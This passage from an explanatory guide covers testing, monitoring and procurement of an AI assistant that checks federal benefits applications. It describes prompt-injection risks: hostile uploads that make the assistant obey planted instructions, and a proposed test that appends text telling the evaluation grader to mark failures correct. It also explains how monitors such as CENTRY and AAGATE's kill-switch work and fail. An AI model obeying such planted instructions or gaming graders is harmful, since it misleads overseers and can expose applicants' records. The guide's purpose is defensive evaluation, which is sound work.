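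| A hostile file makes the assistant send a letter | Avoid | Doesn't let the assistant send letters | Hostile files can still change its list |
| The assistant is unavailable | Accept | Has caseworkers check files by hand | Delays on those days |

Transferring a risk shifts the financial cost to another party, but the harm still falls on the same people. For example, a contract can make a supplier pay $10,000 after a leak, but a stranger will still have read an applicant's diagnosis.

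Avoiding a risk means giving something up, and the loss can be large. If hard cases such as combined photographs make up 5% of applications and the assistant fails on 10% of them, they would account for 250 of the 1,000 false reports a year. The agency could keep all 2,500 of these applications away from the assistant, but at an extra 15 minutes each, that would take 625 hours and prevent only about 50 letters, so it should first try a fix that takes less time.

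### How mitigations fail

Software can propose or apply most of the common mitigations, and each has its own way of failing.

| Mitigation | What a tool can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Flag uploads with text that resembles instructions | Misses a reworded instruction, or blocks a landlord's harmless letter |
| Output filter | Remove names and claim numbers that don't belong to the applicant | Lets through a diagnosis with no name attached, or removes a spouse's name |
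| Narrower permissions | Find access rights that the assistant never uses and withdraw them | A faulty rule leaves archived files open, or a strict one hides a lease in a partner's file |
| Changed instructions | Write and test dozens of wordings | The model sometimes ignores the new wording, or makes a different mistake |
| Human review | Send uncertain cases to a caseworker | Caseworkers approve too quickly, or can't keep up |

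When attacks are rare, most of a filter's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 225,000 images that applicants upload each year are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 2,340 images, only 90 of them hostile. Staff who see about 25 false alarms for every real attack may stop checking carefully.

Narrower permissions protect against disclosures much better than changed instructions do. An assistant instructed never to reveal another applicant's record can still open that record. A document store that blocks access to any other applicant's file works whatever the model requests, provided the access rule is correct. The testers should therefore repeat the 3,000 attempts with planted records and check the store's log for every blocked request. They should also try each route to a file, such as archives and joint claims, since a rule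 can work on one route and fail on another.

Human review is harder to improve with software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of scaling up human checks during rapid rollouts among the barriers practitioners face. A tool can reduce reviewers' work by choosing which cases they see, but it may miss those where the assistant is confidently wrong.

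### Testing the fix

The agency changes the assistant's instructions to reduce false reports. For each required document, the assistant must now cite the page it relied on. Before it reports a document as missing, it must also name the closest matching page. A program can check that a cited page exists, but not that it supports the answer.

The testers run the new version on the same 1,000 applications as before.

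| | New version fails | New version is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version failed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Old version was correct | 4 | 976 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The failure rate has fallen from 2.0% to 1.0%. To find out whether chance could explain this, the agency uses the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the 18 applications where the two versions differ. If the change had made no real difference, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of four or fewer tosses out of 18 landing on one chosen side:

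p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2^18 = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

Here C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 18. A change with no effect would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided about 3% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

At 50,000 applications a year, a 1.0% failure rate means 500 false reports. If caseworkers still catch 80% of them, applicants will receive about 100 needless letters instead of 200.

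The four new failures deserve as much attention as the 14 that disappeared. Perhaps each involves a payslip spread over two photographs, which the assistant reports missing because it can't cite a single page. If so, the agency could let the assistant cite two pages. A team that reran only the 20 old failures would not have found this problem. It might also have overestimated how well the fix worked, because the assistant's answers vary between runs. If the old version fails on each of those 20 applications only half the time, rerunning that same version would appear to fix about ten of them.

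The testers should also rerun the other tests, because an assistant that has to justify each report may report less. If it now finds only 460 of 500 missing documents, or 92%, it fails to meet the 95% required by the agency's second claim.

### Fresh cases and the caseworkers' catch rate

Ten failures in 1,000 give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is within the agency's 2% limit. The agency still shouldn't approve the assistant on this result, because the developers read the 20 failures while designing the fix, so the new instructions may work better on those applications than on next year's.

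The agency should confirm the result on applications that the developers haven't seen, and on more than the 200 in the quarterly fresh set, because two failures in 200 would give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 3.6%. With 1,000 fresh applications, the assistant could fail at most 11 and still meet the limit, and if its true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 70% chance of passing. With 2,000, it could fail at most 27, and its chance of passing at the same true rate would be about 95%. The agency should also run the old version on the same applications so that it can again compare the two case by case.

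The estimate of 100 letters also assumes that caseworkers still catch 80% of false reports. The new citations could change that in either direction:

- A caseworker can open the cited page and spot a mistake in seconds, which would raise the catch rate.
- A page number can look like proof that someone has already checked, which would lower it.
- The fix may have removed mainly the obvious errors, leaving those that people also find hard to see.

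With 500 false reports a year, a 90% catch rate would result in 50 letters, while a 60% rate would result in 200 and erase the whole benefit of the fix. The agency therefore has to repeat its experiment with known errors, this time with the citations on screen.

### Residual risk and the decision to deploy

NIST defines negative residual risks in Manage 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" to those who acquire the system and to its end users. Read literally, this leaves out what remains of a partly treated risk, as well as risks to the applicants, who never use the assistant. The agency should record both.

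The usual place for this is a risk register, a list of risks with their treatments and owners. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide, explains how such registers can feed into a risk profile for a whole organisation. The agency's entry for false reports might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0% of applications, about 200 letters a year |
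| Treatment | Page citations, in version 4 of the instructions |
| Retest | 1.0%, on applications that the developers had seen |
| Residual risk | About 100 letters a year at an 80% catch rate; neither figure confirmed |
| Person responsible | Head of claims |
| Next review | After 2,000 fresh applications |

An entry of "100 letters a year" alone would be shorter but would hide the two assumptions behind it.

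On this evidence, the agency shouldn't deploy the assistant fully, but it could justify a restricted pilot if the document store passes its tests. The pilot could supply the fresh cases. Two clerks would independently check each of the first 2,000 lists before any letter went out, so a false report would use staff time but wouldn't delay anyone's payment. At 15 minutes per clerk for each list, the checks would take 1,000 hours.

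Before the pilot starts, someone also needs the authority to switch the assistant off. Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms and clear responsibilities for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. At the agency, switching the assistant off is practical only while enough caseworkers still know how to check a file without it.

### Monitoring live cases

Monitoring checks whether the test results still hold in actual use. Rao and colleagues divide it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The agency's false reports fall under functionality, and the caseworkers' catch rate falls under human factors. Federal policy also sets monitoring requirements for agencies, but no alarm thresholds for this assistant.

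The most direct method is to check a random sample of live cases. If reviewers check 400 applications a month at 15 minutes each, without knowing what the caseworker decided, this takes 100 hours a month. Caseworkers' corrections and applicants' complaints take less time to collect, but they include only the errors somebody noticed.

If the failure rate stays at 1%, the sample will contain four failures in an average month. Some months will have more by chance, so the agency has to decide how many should raise an alarm.

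| Failures that raise an alarm | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in a month if the rate is 2% | Alarm in a month if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 75% | 69% | 96% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 22% | 41% | 85% |
| 11 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 18% | 66% |

A threshold of nine is reasonable for false reports. If the failure rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would take about two and a half months on average to go off, and about 20 extra letters would go out in that time. The same delay would be unacceptable for disclosures, so a single confirmed disclosure should raise an alarm immediately.

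Human labeling is the expensive part of this method. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) cites a recent attempt to reduce that cost, prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many automated labels with a small set of true ones and guarantees a limit on false alarms. This is attractive for the agency, which already has an imperfect automated grader.

Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning because a program can measure them without knowing which answers are wrong. It could track the share of combined photographs, the languages of the documents and the length of each file. If the assistant fails on 10% of combined photographs and 0.5% of everything else, its overall failure rate would rise from about 1.0% to 1.9% if combined photographs went from 5% to 15% of applications, even if the assistant itself did not change.

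But an unusual input may be harmless. For example, a local employer may have redesigned its payslips. Tracking many signals also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, about 18% of weeks would have at least one. The agency could reserve urgent alarms for a few signals and use the rest to prompt a closer look at some recent cases.

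### When to repeat the full test

Some events make the old results unreliable even if no alarm has gone off. The agency should repeat the full test after any of these:

- The supplier updates or replaces the language model.
- The agency makes a major change to the instructions, search software, image reader or access rules.
- The benefit rules or application forms change.
- The agency gives the assistant a new task or a new group of users.
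- Reviewers confirm a disclosure or a lasting rise in failures.

Supplier updates are the hardest to control. Participants in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. The agency's contract could require a fixed model version, 30 days' notice of any change and access to the old version until the retest is finished. To detect unannounced changes, a program could send the assistant the same 50 invented applications every night. If many of the answers suddenly changed, the agency would have reason to call the supplier, though a set that small could miss a subtle change.

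### CENTRY's continuous estimates

A monthly sample can leave a problem unnoticed for weeks. CENTRY, which Banerjee and Raju published in November 2026, is a design for updating the estimate of risk after every interaction. The monitor treats the AI system as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. **Predict:** estimate how likely each kind of response is.
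2. **Surprise:** compare the prediction with the actual response. The measure is −log(p), where p is the probability that the monitor gave to that response.
3. **Explain:** infer whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source of risk, and give each a rating from 0 to 1.
4. **Learn:** update the monitor and its policy for choosing interventions.

If a rating is above its permitted budget, the monitor can change the system's configuration, for example by switching off a data source.

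In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, a medical assistant usually gives cautious answers to questions about combining medicines. The monitor assigns a 4% probability to a confident answer without a source. When such an answer appears, its surprise is −log(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5. The data risk rating is 0.977, far above its budget of 0.3, while the hardware and model risk ratings are within their budgets. CENTRY then requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer, and forecasts that the data risk rating will fall to 0.02.

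Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers and the formula behind the forecast. They ran no experiment on a real AI system, so the example shows how the calculation works but is not evidence that the intervention would make anyone safer.

The paper's main results are mathematical proofs, which depend on strong assumptions. One limits the probability of a false alarm at each step:

P(false alarm) ≤ ½ × exp(−d² / 2v)

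Here d is the distance between the alarm threshold and the usual average of the monitor's estimate, and v is the variance of that estimate. With a threshold three standard deviations above the average, the limit on the false alarm rate is about 0.56%, or up to 278 false alarms in 50,000 applications. This holds only if the estimate follows a stable normal distribution, which the agency would have to check.

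A second theorem gives an upper bound on the expected delay before the monitor detects a lasting change. It assumes that the monitor is given the new conditions from the moment they begin, but the agency would not have this information after an unannounced model update.

CENTRY would also need training examples, from controlled experiments or incident investigations, that link unusual behaviour to its causes. Without good examples, the monitor may attribute a fault in the model to the data. CENTRY's three sources of risk don't explicitly include caseworkers, and it isn't obvious where a faulty access rule would belong.

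Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that surprise does not measure harm either. An assistant that misreads every foreign lease in the same way would be quite predictable. They propose testing CENTRY by degrading one component and checking that the corresponding rating rises while the others stay steady. An agency could reasonably ask for this test before buying any product marketed as diagnosing the source of a risk.

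### AAGATE and control over agents

An agent that acts on its own can do damage before a reviewer sees a sample. Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, propose a platform that watches agents and can cut them off. Its name stands for Agentic AI Governance Assurance & Trust Engine, and its components follow the four functions of the AI RMF:

| Function | Main components |
|---|---|
| Govern | Checks that only signed software runs, written policies turned into code, and an optional public ledger of events |
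| Map | A register of agents, and a single gateway for every action that affects an outside system |
| Measure | A profile of each agent's normal behaviour, and risk scores for unusual events |
| Manage | A second agent that reviews planned actions, and a switch that cuts off network access |

If the benefits agency let its assistant send letters, each request would go to the gateway. The gateway would check it against rules, such as a list of permitted addresses and a daily limit, then send the letter and log the result. A "shadow" agent running a different model would review the assistant's plan. If the shadow agent raised a critical alert, an orchestrating program would block all the assistant's outgoing connections.

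The gateway is the most convincing part of the design because it limits what an agent can do even if the agent behaves badly. The scoring is weaker because a low rating can largely cancel out a high one. In one example, a suspicious software component scores 9.3 out of 10 for technical severity but only 1.0 for agent-specific risk. The combined score is 5.0, so the platform only tracks the problem, patches it and notifies the owner.

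Automatic shutdown also needs a low false alarm rate. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the shadow agent wrongly marks one in 1,000 as critical, the agent will lose its connection about once a day. Operators might then raise the threshold or turn the switch off. In one table, Huang and colleagues make the orchestrating program responsible for its own shutdown thresholds, although executives remain accountable for them. It would be safer for people to control both the thresholds and the switch.

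Huang and colleagues published AAGATE as an open-source prototype with screenshots, but no experiment. They report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and no timing test to support the term "millisecond kill-switch." Their mapping to the AI RMF shows where each component is meant to help. To use AAGATE as evidence, an agency would have to run its own attacks and ordinary tasks through the platform and count how many of each it stopped.

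### When an alarm becomes an incident

Detecting a problem is of little use if nobody knows what to do next. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Manage 4.1 and 4.3 call for such a plan and for telling affected communities about incidents.

If a caseworker finds a stranger's medical certificate in the assistant's list, the agency should switch off the assistant's access to files, save the logs and work out who else may have been affected. It then has to tell those applicants, repair the fault and retest. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly put verifying and strengthening containment ahead of restarting an agent. Afterwards, the agency should add the case to its test set.

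The agency has to keep enough evidence for this to work. If it deletes logs after 30 days and the caseworker reports the certificate after 45, it may never identify the other applicants. But keeping every log for years would create a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues list this conflict among the barriers to monitoring.

NIST has begun to study incidents of this kind. In November 2026 it published Internal Report 8621, on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of the report, names several areas for future work:

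- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users
- resources to help model developers prepare
- updates to NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61

The latest revision of SP 800-61, finished in April 2025, organizes incident response around the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025). This structure suits security incidents, such as a stolen password, better than model failures, such as a model that starts misreading leases.

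At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of incident (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first is an attack on an AI system, such as prompt injection or data poisoning. The second is harm from misuse or malfunction, including hallucinations and operational failures. NIST plans separate work on each. The distinction is sensible, but the agency using the assistant may not know at first which kind of incident it has. Either a hostile upload or a broken access rule could put the same certificate in the wrong list, so the security team and the assistant's developers need to investigate together.

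The agency's most common problem may also get less attention than the rarer ones. Raunak and Cihon describe the second line of work as focused on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". A few hundred unnecessary letters would be unlikely to count as that kind of harm, though a late payment can be serious for the person waiting for it.

Information sharing is another weak point. Rao and colleagues note that existing incident databases use different criteria and that companies and agencies lack a central place to report AI incidents. The evidence for these gaps is published papers and the views of workshop participants, not a count of incidents that organisations handled badly. Still, the gaps could hurt the benefits agency. If false reports rise after a model update, only the supplier knows what changed, and only the agency knows which applicants received letters. Until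 there is clearer guidance, their contract should specify which logs each side keeps, how quickly the supplier must answer questions and who informs the applicants.

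## Adapting commercial and open-source tools for high-stakes government use

The benefits agency can run its tests with free or commercial software, but the agency itself has to write the cases, set the limits and check the grader. The US Army wanted companies to take over more of that work. In March 2024 it launched xTechScalable AI 2, a prize competition that asked small businesses for automated tools to evaluate AI risk against a framework.

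### The Army's call for tools

The Department of Defense published the Army's request under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme that pays small companies to develop technology. The Army sought ways to "evaluate, quantify, and mitigate risk against an AI Risk Management Framework". Because it wrote "an" and didn't name NIST, a company could presumably have used another framework.

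The Army gave priority to automated tools that could:

- identify, classify and quantify several kinds of risk and propose mitigations, even for "black box" models
- accept model designs, outputs, source code and details of data infrastructure, for text, imagery and radio-frequency data
- apply standard evaluation methods and mitigation strategies across the whole Army
- serve everyone from program offices to end users

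It also wanted a baseline of how pre-trained models perform on risk-related tests, some first benchmarks for defence tasks, and a record of how models change with fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data. A supplier's test results may no longer apply after fine-tuning. For example, a model that refused 99 of 100 hostile requests when the supplier tested it might refuse only 90 after the Army trains it on maintenance manuals.

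Some of these requirements conflict. The Army hoped the tool would reduce the mental effort soldiers spend on validation, but it should also serve a program office. A soldier needs to know whether to rely on a model for today's task, while the program office needs failure rates, intervals and version numbers.

The Army knew that commercial and open-source tools existed, but it wanted a version adapted for military use, which it would test on its own use cases. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) describes the wider plan to bring commercial AI into a government-owned environment. In that article, Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said that such an environment can make it easier to deal with poisoned data and hostile attacks.

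| Stage | Limit | What the company delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $250,000 for up to 6 months | A feasibility study and a concept demonstration |
| Direct to Phase II | $2 million for 18 months | Prototypes that are easy for a soldier to operate, for selected units to evaluate |
| Phase III | No amount stated | More mature prototypes, which the Army evaluates in a realistic field environment |

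Only winners of the competition could apply for these contracts. The U.S. Army offered up to $603,000 in prizes and asked for concept papers by 17 May 2024. It received more than 200 applications, according to *XTECH SCALABLE AI 2 COMPETITION* (Comanse, 2024). The Army picked 16 teams and gave each $10,000. Bang then met every team online, and 12 finalists went on to Washington in October. Protopia AI won the $100,000 first prize for a platform that doesn't measure risk but may reduce it, since it is meant to make data available to AI securely.

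Not all 12 finalists were risk tools, because the competition also covered testing the data and training behind AI models, and software that groups enemy units on a map. Reaching the final is also weak evidence that a tool works, because the Army's accounts describe papers, meetings and demonstrations, but no trial in which the tools had to find planted faults.

### What the awards promised

At least two companies have since announced contracts. In December 2025, Dynamo AI (2025) announced a Direct to Phase II award for automated risk management. The company promised evaluations tailored to Army uses, guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and automated stress tests for data leaks, jailbreaks and hallucinations. It says the Army will have a toolkit ready to deploy at the end of the project.

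Striveworks announced a Phase II award in January 2026 under the topic on testing AI pipelines. The company promised to integrate its evaluation service further into Army systems, compare models in real time and find hidden weaknesses by analysing metadata, such as when and where a sensor recorded an image.

Neither announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of hours saved, and no results from either contract appear to be public. It is still a little early to expect them. If Dynamo AI's contract began around the time of its announcement and lasts the full 18 months, it will end in mid-2027. Results on classified systems may never be published, but the Army could still report how many planted faults each tool found without describing the faults.

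Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results of their tests. Dynamo AI sells guardrails as well as tests, so finding many weaknesses could help it sell guardrails. Striveworks sells a platform for building and running models, and an Army command-and-control programme already uses it, so the company might have to evaluate models that run on its own platform. Neither arrangement is improper, but the Army has good reason to have someone else check a sample of the results.

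The Army has since held another competition. The U.S. Army's *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* describes the winners' products as shaping future AI risk management across the Army.

### One test system for every vendor

By 2026 the Defense Department wanted tools that could test any company's AI. In March its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in requesting an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is a test runner with tools for scoring, reporting and monitoring. The request closed on 24 March. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

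The same month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, began working with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since become CAISSI. GSA runs USAi, a secure AI platform for federal staff. The center is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows.

| | Army call | MYSTIC DEPOT | GSA and NIST |
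|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure and reduce the risk of Army AI systems | Assess any vendor's AI against government criteria | Test models before federal staff use them |
| Who supplies the tools | Small businesses | Companies that answer the request | NIST, with guidance on method |
| Where the tests run | Army units and program offices | Unclassified systems, classified cloud and machines with no outside connection | USAi and the agencies' own workflows |
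| Source of test cases | Army use cases | Benchmarks for particular missions | Daily federal work |

Besides sending prompts to a model, vendors responding to the request for MYSTIC DEPOT have to simulate failing networks reproducibly, run automated attacks and make the benchmarks hard to game. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that the test harness should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

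The comparison with people matters because people can underuse a good system as well as trust a bad one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a military research programme on AI pilots for air combat. Expert test pilots could override the software and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The benefits agency has mostly worried about the opposite problem, caseworkers approving the assistant's lists without checking them.

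DIU also wants the harness to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is hard because giving every model the same prompt favors models that happen to suit that prompt, while letting vendors tune their own prompts favors companies with more engineers. Reporting both results would at least show how much the choice of prompting method affects scores.

According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks should have baselines that use open models. This requirement is sensible because a government tester can keep a copy of an open model and rerun it two years later, whereas a supplier may have withdrawn its commercial model by then. If the saved model's score is different, something in the test has changed.

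GSA and NIST have the more modest task, and their work may help federal staff sooner. They also plan evaluation guidelines and checklists, which the benefits agency could use to check that it hadn't missed a step.

### Rules for civilian agencies

The main rule for AI in federal civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Having a person in the loop doesn't by itself remove a system from this category.

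Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, with comments from an agency reviewer who took no part in development. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI. Unlike the AI RMF, these requirements are binding, but an agency could use much of the same evidence for both.

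Vought also covers commercial models that an agency can't inspect. The agency may send questions to the service and observe the answers, or give its test data to the vendor and get results back. The benefits agency should choose the first method whenever it can, because in the second the vendor tests its own model.

OMB requires agencies to presume that AI used to process requests for federal benefits is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action. If caseworkers usually send whatever letter the assistant's list of missing documents implies, the list is a principal basis for that letter, even though the benefits agency might argue that the caseworker decides whether to send it. The agency would be safer to treat the assistant as high-impact. An official who concluded otherwise would have to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

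The pilot with 2,000 fresh applications could be exempt from the minimum practices. OMB allows this for pilots of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified. Applicants should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency still has to apply the practices where practicable.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category and waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos. An inventory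 can show whether an agency filled in a field, but not the quality of the test behind it.

What counts as high-impact AI is still changing. In August the Office of Personnel Management said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, so a hiring tool's classification depends largely on whether its output is actually the basis for the decision.

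GSA's new contract clause on large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026, gives evaluators more power. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Suppliers should therefore be unable to rely on standard terms that forbid automated testing.

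The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance. The benefits agency handles about 960 applications a week. If an update raised the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 2%, a week's delay would mean about ten extra false reports and two needless letters, which is tolerable. Seven days could be far too long if a change exposed records. Reporting also depends on the supplier noticing the problem and considering it material, so the agency should still negotiate for 30 days' notice before any change and keep running its nightly test.

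GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its acquisition rules and plans a formal rulemaking later, so the wording may change. The clause covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. That could include a testing tool that sends applicants' files to an automated grader.

### Rules for military and intelligence use

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. For these systems, the memorandum refers to other policies, including the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Military departments count as agencies under the memorandum, so it would probably cover an assistant that handles routine housing requests on an ordinary Army network. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices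 for high-impact AI, though OMB encourages them to follow those practices.

A presidential memo in June 2026 pushed national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and form deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Demand for tests has also grown. In January, DefenseScoop reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency was looking for ways to speed up the adoption and acceptance of AI, and its request included validation tools.

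Critics doubt that testing will keep up. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, says the department halved its office for operational testing. She also argues that commercial models would probably fail to meet the usual defence thresholds. Automated tools might make up for some lost staff, but experienced testers would have to set them up and question their results, and a smaller office has fewer of those testers.

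### What transfers from commercial use

Some parts of a commercial tool work as well in government, but others need so much rebuilding that the purchase price is a poor predictor of the final cost.

| Part of the tool | Does it transfer? | What the government user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that sends inputs and saves answers | Usually | Connect it to the whole system, not only the model |
| Statistics | Usually | Choose the failure, the sample and the limit |
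| Known attack techniques | Partly | Give them new goals, such as opening a claimant's file |
| Automated grader | Partly | Measure its errors on answers that its own staff have labelled |
| Test cases and answer key | Rarely | Write them from real work |
| Severity scale | Rarely | Replace it |
| Online service | Not on an isolated network | Install and maintain a local copy |

Writing the test cases usually takes the most work. A vendor can supply thousands of questions about refunds and passwords, but not a benefits agency's rule on which leases count as proof of address. In a memo on benchmarks, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes the same argument for defence. It recommends tests for particular uses over broad commercial metrics, with measures such as correct identification in satellite images, response time in fast decisions and performance under stress.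 It proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, but doesn't estimate how many missions the extra money would cover.

A tool's severity scale can be wrong even if all its tests are right. Many commercial buyers worry most about a chatbot that insults a customer, so a scanner may rate offensive language "high" and a factual error "low". The benefits agency would have to reverse these ratings, because only a caseworker sees the assistant's language, while a factual error can delay someone's rent money. For software that identifies vehicles, a simple accuracy score counts a missed tank and a bus labelled as a tank as one error each, although the first may endanger soldiers and the second may get the bus's passengers killed. Defence teams can define their own levels of consequence with DoD's DAGR guide, but they then have to configure the tool to use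 them.

A classified, isolated network can't reach the supplier's servers, so the tool, its grader and the model under test all have to run locally. Someone has to carry in each update by an approved route, and the library of attacks becomes outdated in the meantime. Only people with the right clearance can label the test cases. If the model fails on a classified document, the supplier's engineers may not be allowed to see the failure, which makes it hard for them to fix. The test report may also need protection because it lists weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

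An open-source tool has an advantage here because the agency can read the code, change it and keep a copy. But GSA's clause may treat the models inside the tool differently. It distinguishes fully open models, which publish their code and training data, from open-weight models, which publish only their parameters. According to Will, contractors needn't pass requirements on foreign control down to fully open models or other open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The requirements could therefore apply to an open-source scanner's open-weight grader but not to the rest of the scanner.

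### An acceptance test for a tool

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits agency a tool and claims that it can automatically find faults in the assistant. Before relying on it, the agency should test the tool much as it tested the assistant, with known answers and a limit that it sets beforehand.

Staff who don't work for the vendor make 50 copies of the assistant in an isolated environment and plant one fault in each, without telling the vendor what the faults are. To pass, the tool must find at least 80% of the faults, including at least nine of the ten that could expose records.

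| Planted fault | Copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys instructions in uploaded files | 10 | 10 |
| The output filter lets other applicants' names through | 10 | 10 |
| The standing instructions cite a repealed rule | 10 | 9 |
| The image reader drops the second page | 10 | 8 |
| An access rule leaves archived files open | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 38 |

The result is 76%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 86%. That is a little under the limit, but the more serious problem is that the tool missed nine of the ten faulty access rules, the kind of fault that could cause the agency's worst failure. The tool may never have searched the archive, which the vendor may be able to fix in an afternoon. The agency should then plant new faults and test again, because the vendor has now seen the old ones.

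Planted faults also give a rough estimate of what the tool has left behind. Suppose it also reports 19 faults that nobody planted and that reviewers confirm. If those faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, then:

estimated real faults = real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found = 19 × 50 / 38 = 25

About six faults would remain. The assumption is strong, since people tend to plant faults they can imagine. If the remaining faults are mostly in access rules, there may be many more than six.

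False alarms also take staff time. If the tool raised 240 alerts and 57 were real, staff would have to dismiss the other 183. At 20 minutes each, that is 61 hours of work, which the agency should subtract from any time the tool saves.

The vendor advertises that its tool catches 95% of errors in scanned invoices. The agency tests it on its own data, the 1,000 applications in which reviewers found 20 false reports, and it catches 14, or 70%. The confidence interval is wide, about 48% to 85%, but excludes the advertised 95%. The agency could get a more precise estimate by adding failures from its hard cases. A military buyer would do the same with its own images or radio signals, preferably including some collected in bad weather or by damaged sensors.

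The agency installs the tool on a machine with no internet connection and repeats the test. Some tools won't start because they can't check their licence. Others start but use a smaller local grader and find fewer faults, so the agency needs a separate score for this version. The benefits agency doesn't run a classified network, but the test would still be useful because each connection the tool attempts is a place where applicants' medical records might have been sent.

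The tool's logs should let an outsider trace an alert to the input, the full answer, the versions and the grader's decision. The agency can test this by asking someone who has never used the tool to reproduce 20 alerts picked at random. It also has to decide how long to keep the logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI outputs and audit trails can become federal records, for example when an agency relies on them in a decision. The agency may then dispose of them only under an approved schedule. A tool that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days could destroy the evidence for a launch decision.

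The evaluation tool holds passwords to the assistant, hostile files and a list of unrepaired weaknesses, so an attacker might target it rather than the assistant. As software on a federal network, it needs its own authorisation under SP 800-37. The agency should also test whether the tool's grader can be manipulated. Testers could take 20 answers known to be failures and add a sentence to each telling the grader to mark it as correct. If even one verdict changes, an attacker who controls an uploaded file may be able to hide a successful attack from the test.

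The agency needs to know whether the licence lets it keep using the last version of a commercial tool if the vendor closes or is bought by a model supplier. OMB advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data, including improvements such as labels, and to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. The 850 hours of labelling are probably worth more to the agency than the software, so the contract should say that the agency owns the cases, labels and results and can export them in a common format. With open-source software, there may be no one obliged to fix faults. The agency can pay a company for support or train two of its own staff to maintain the software, in case one leaves.

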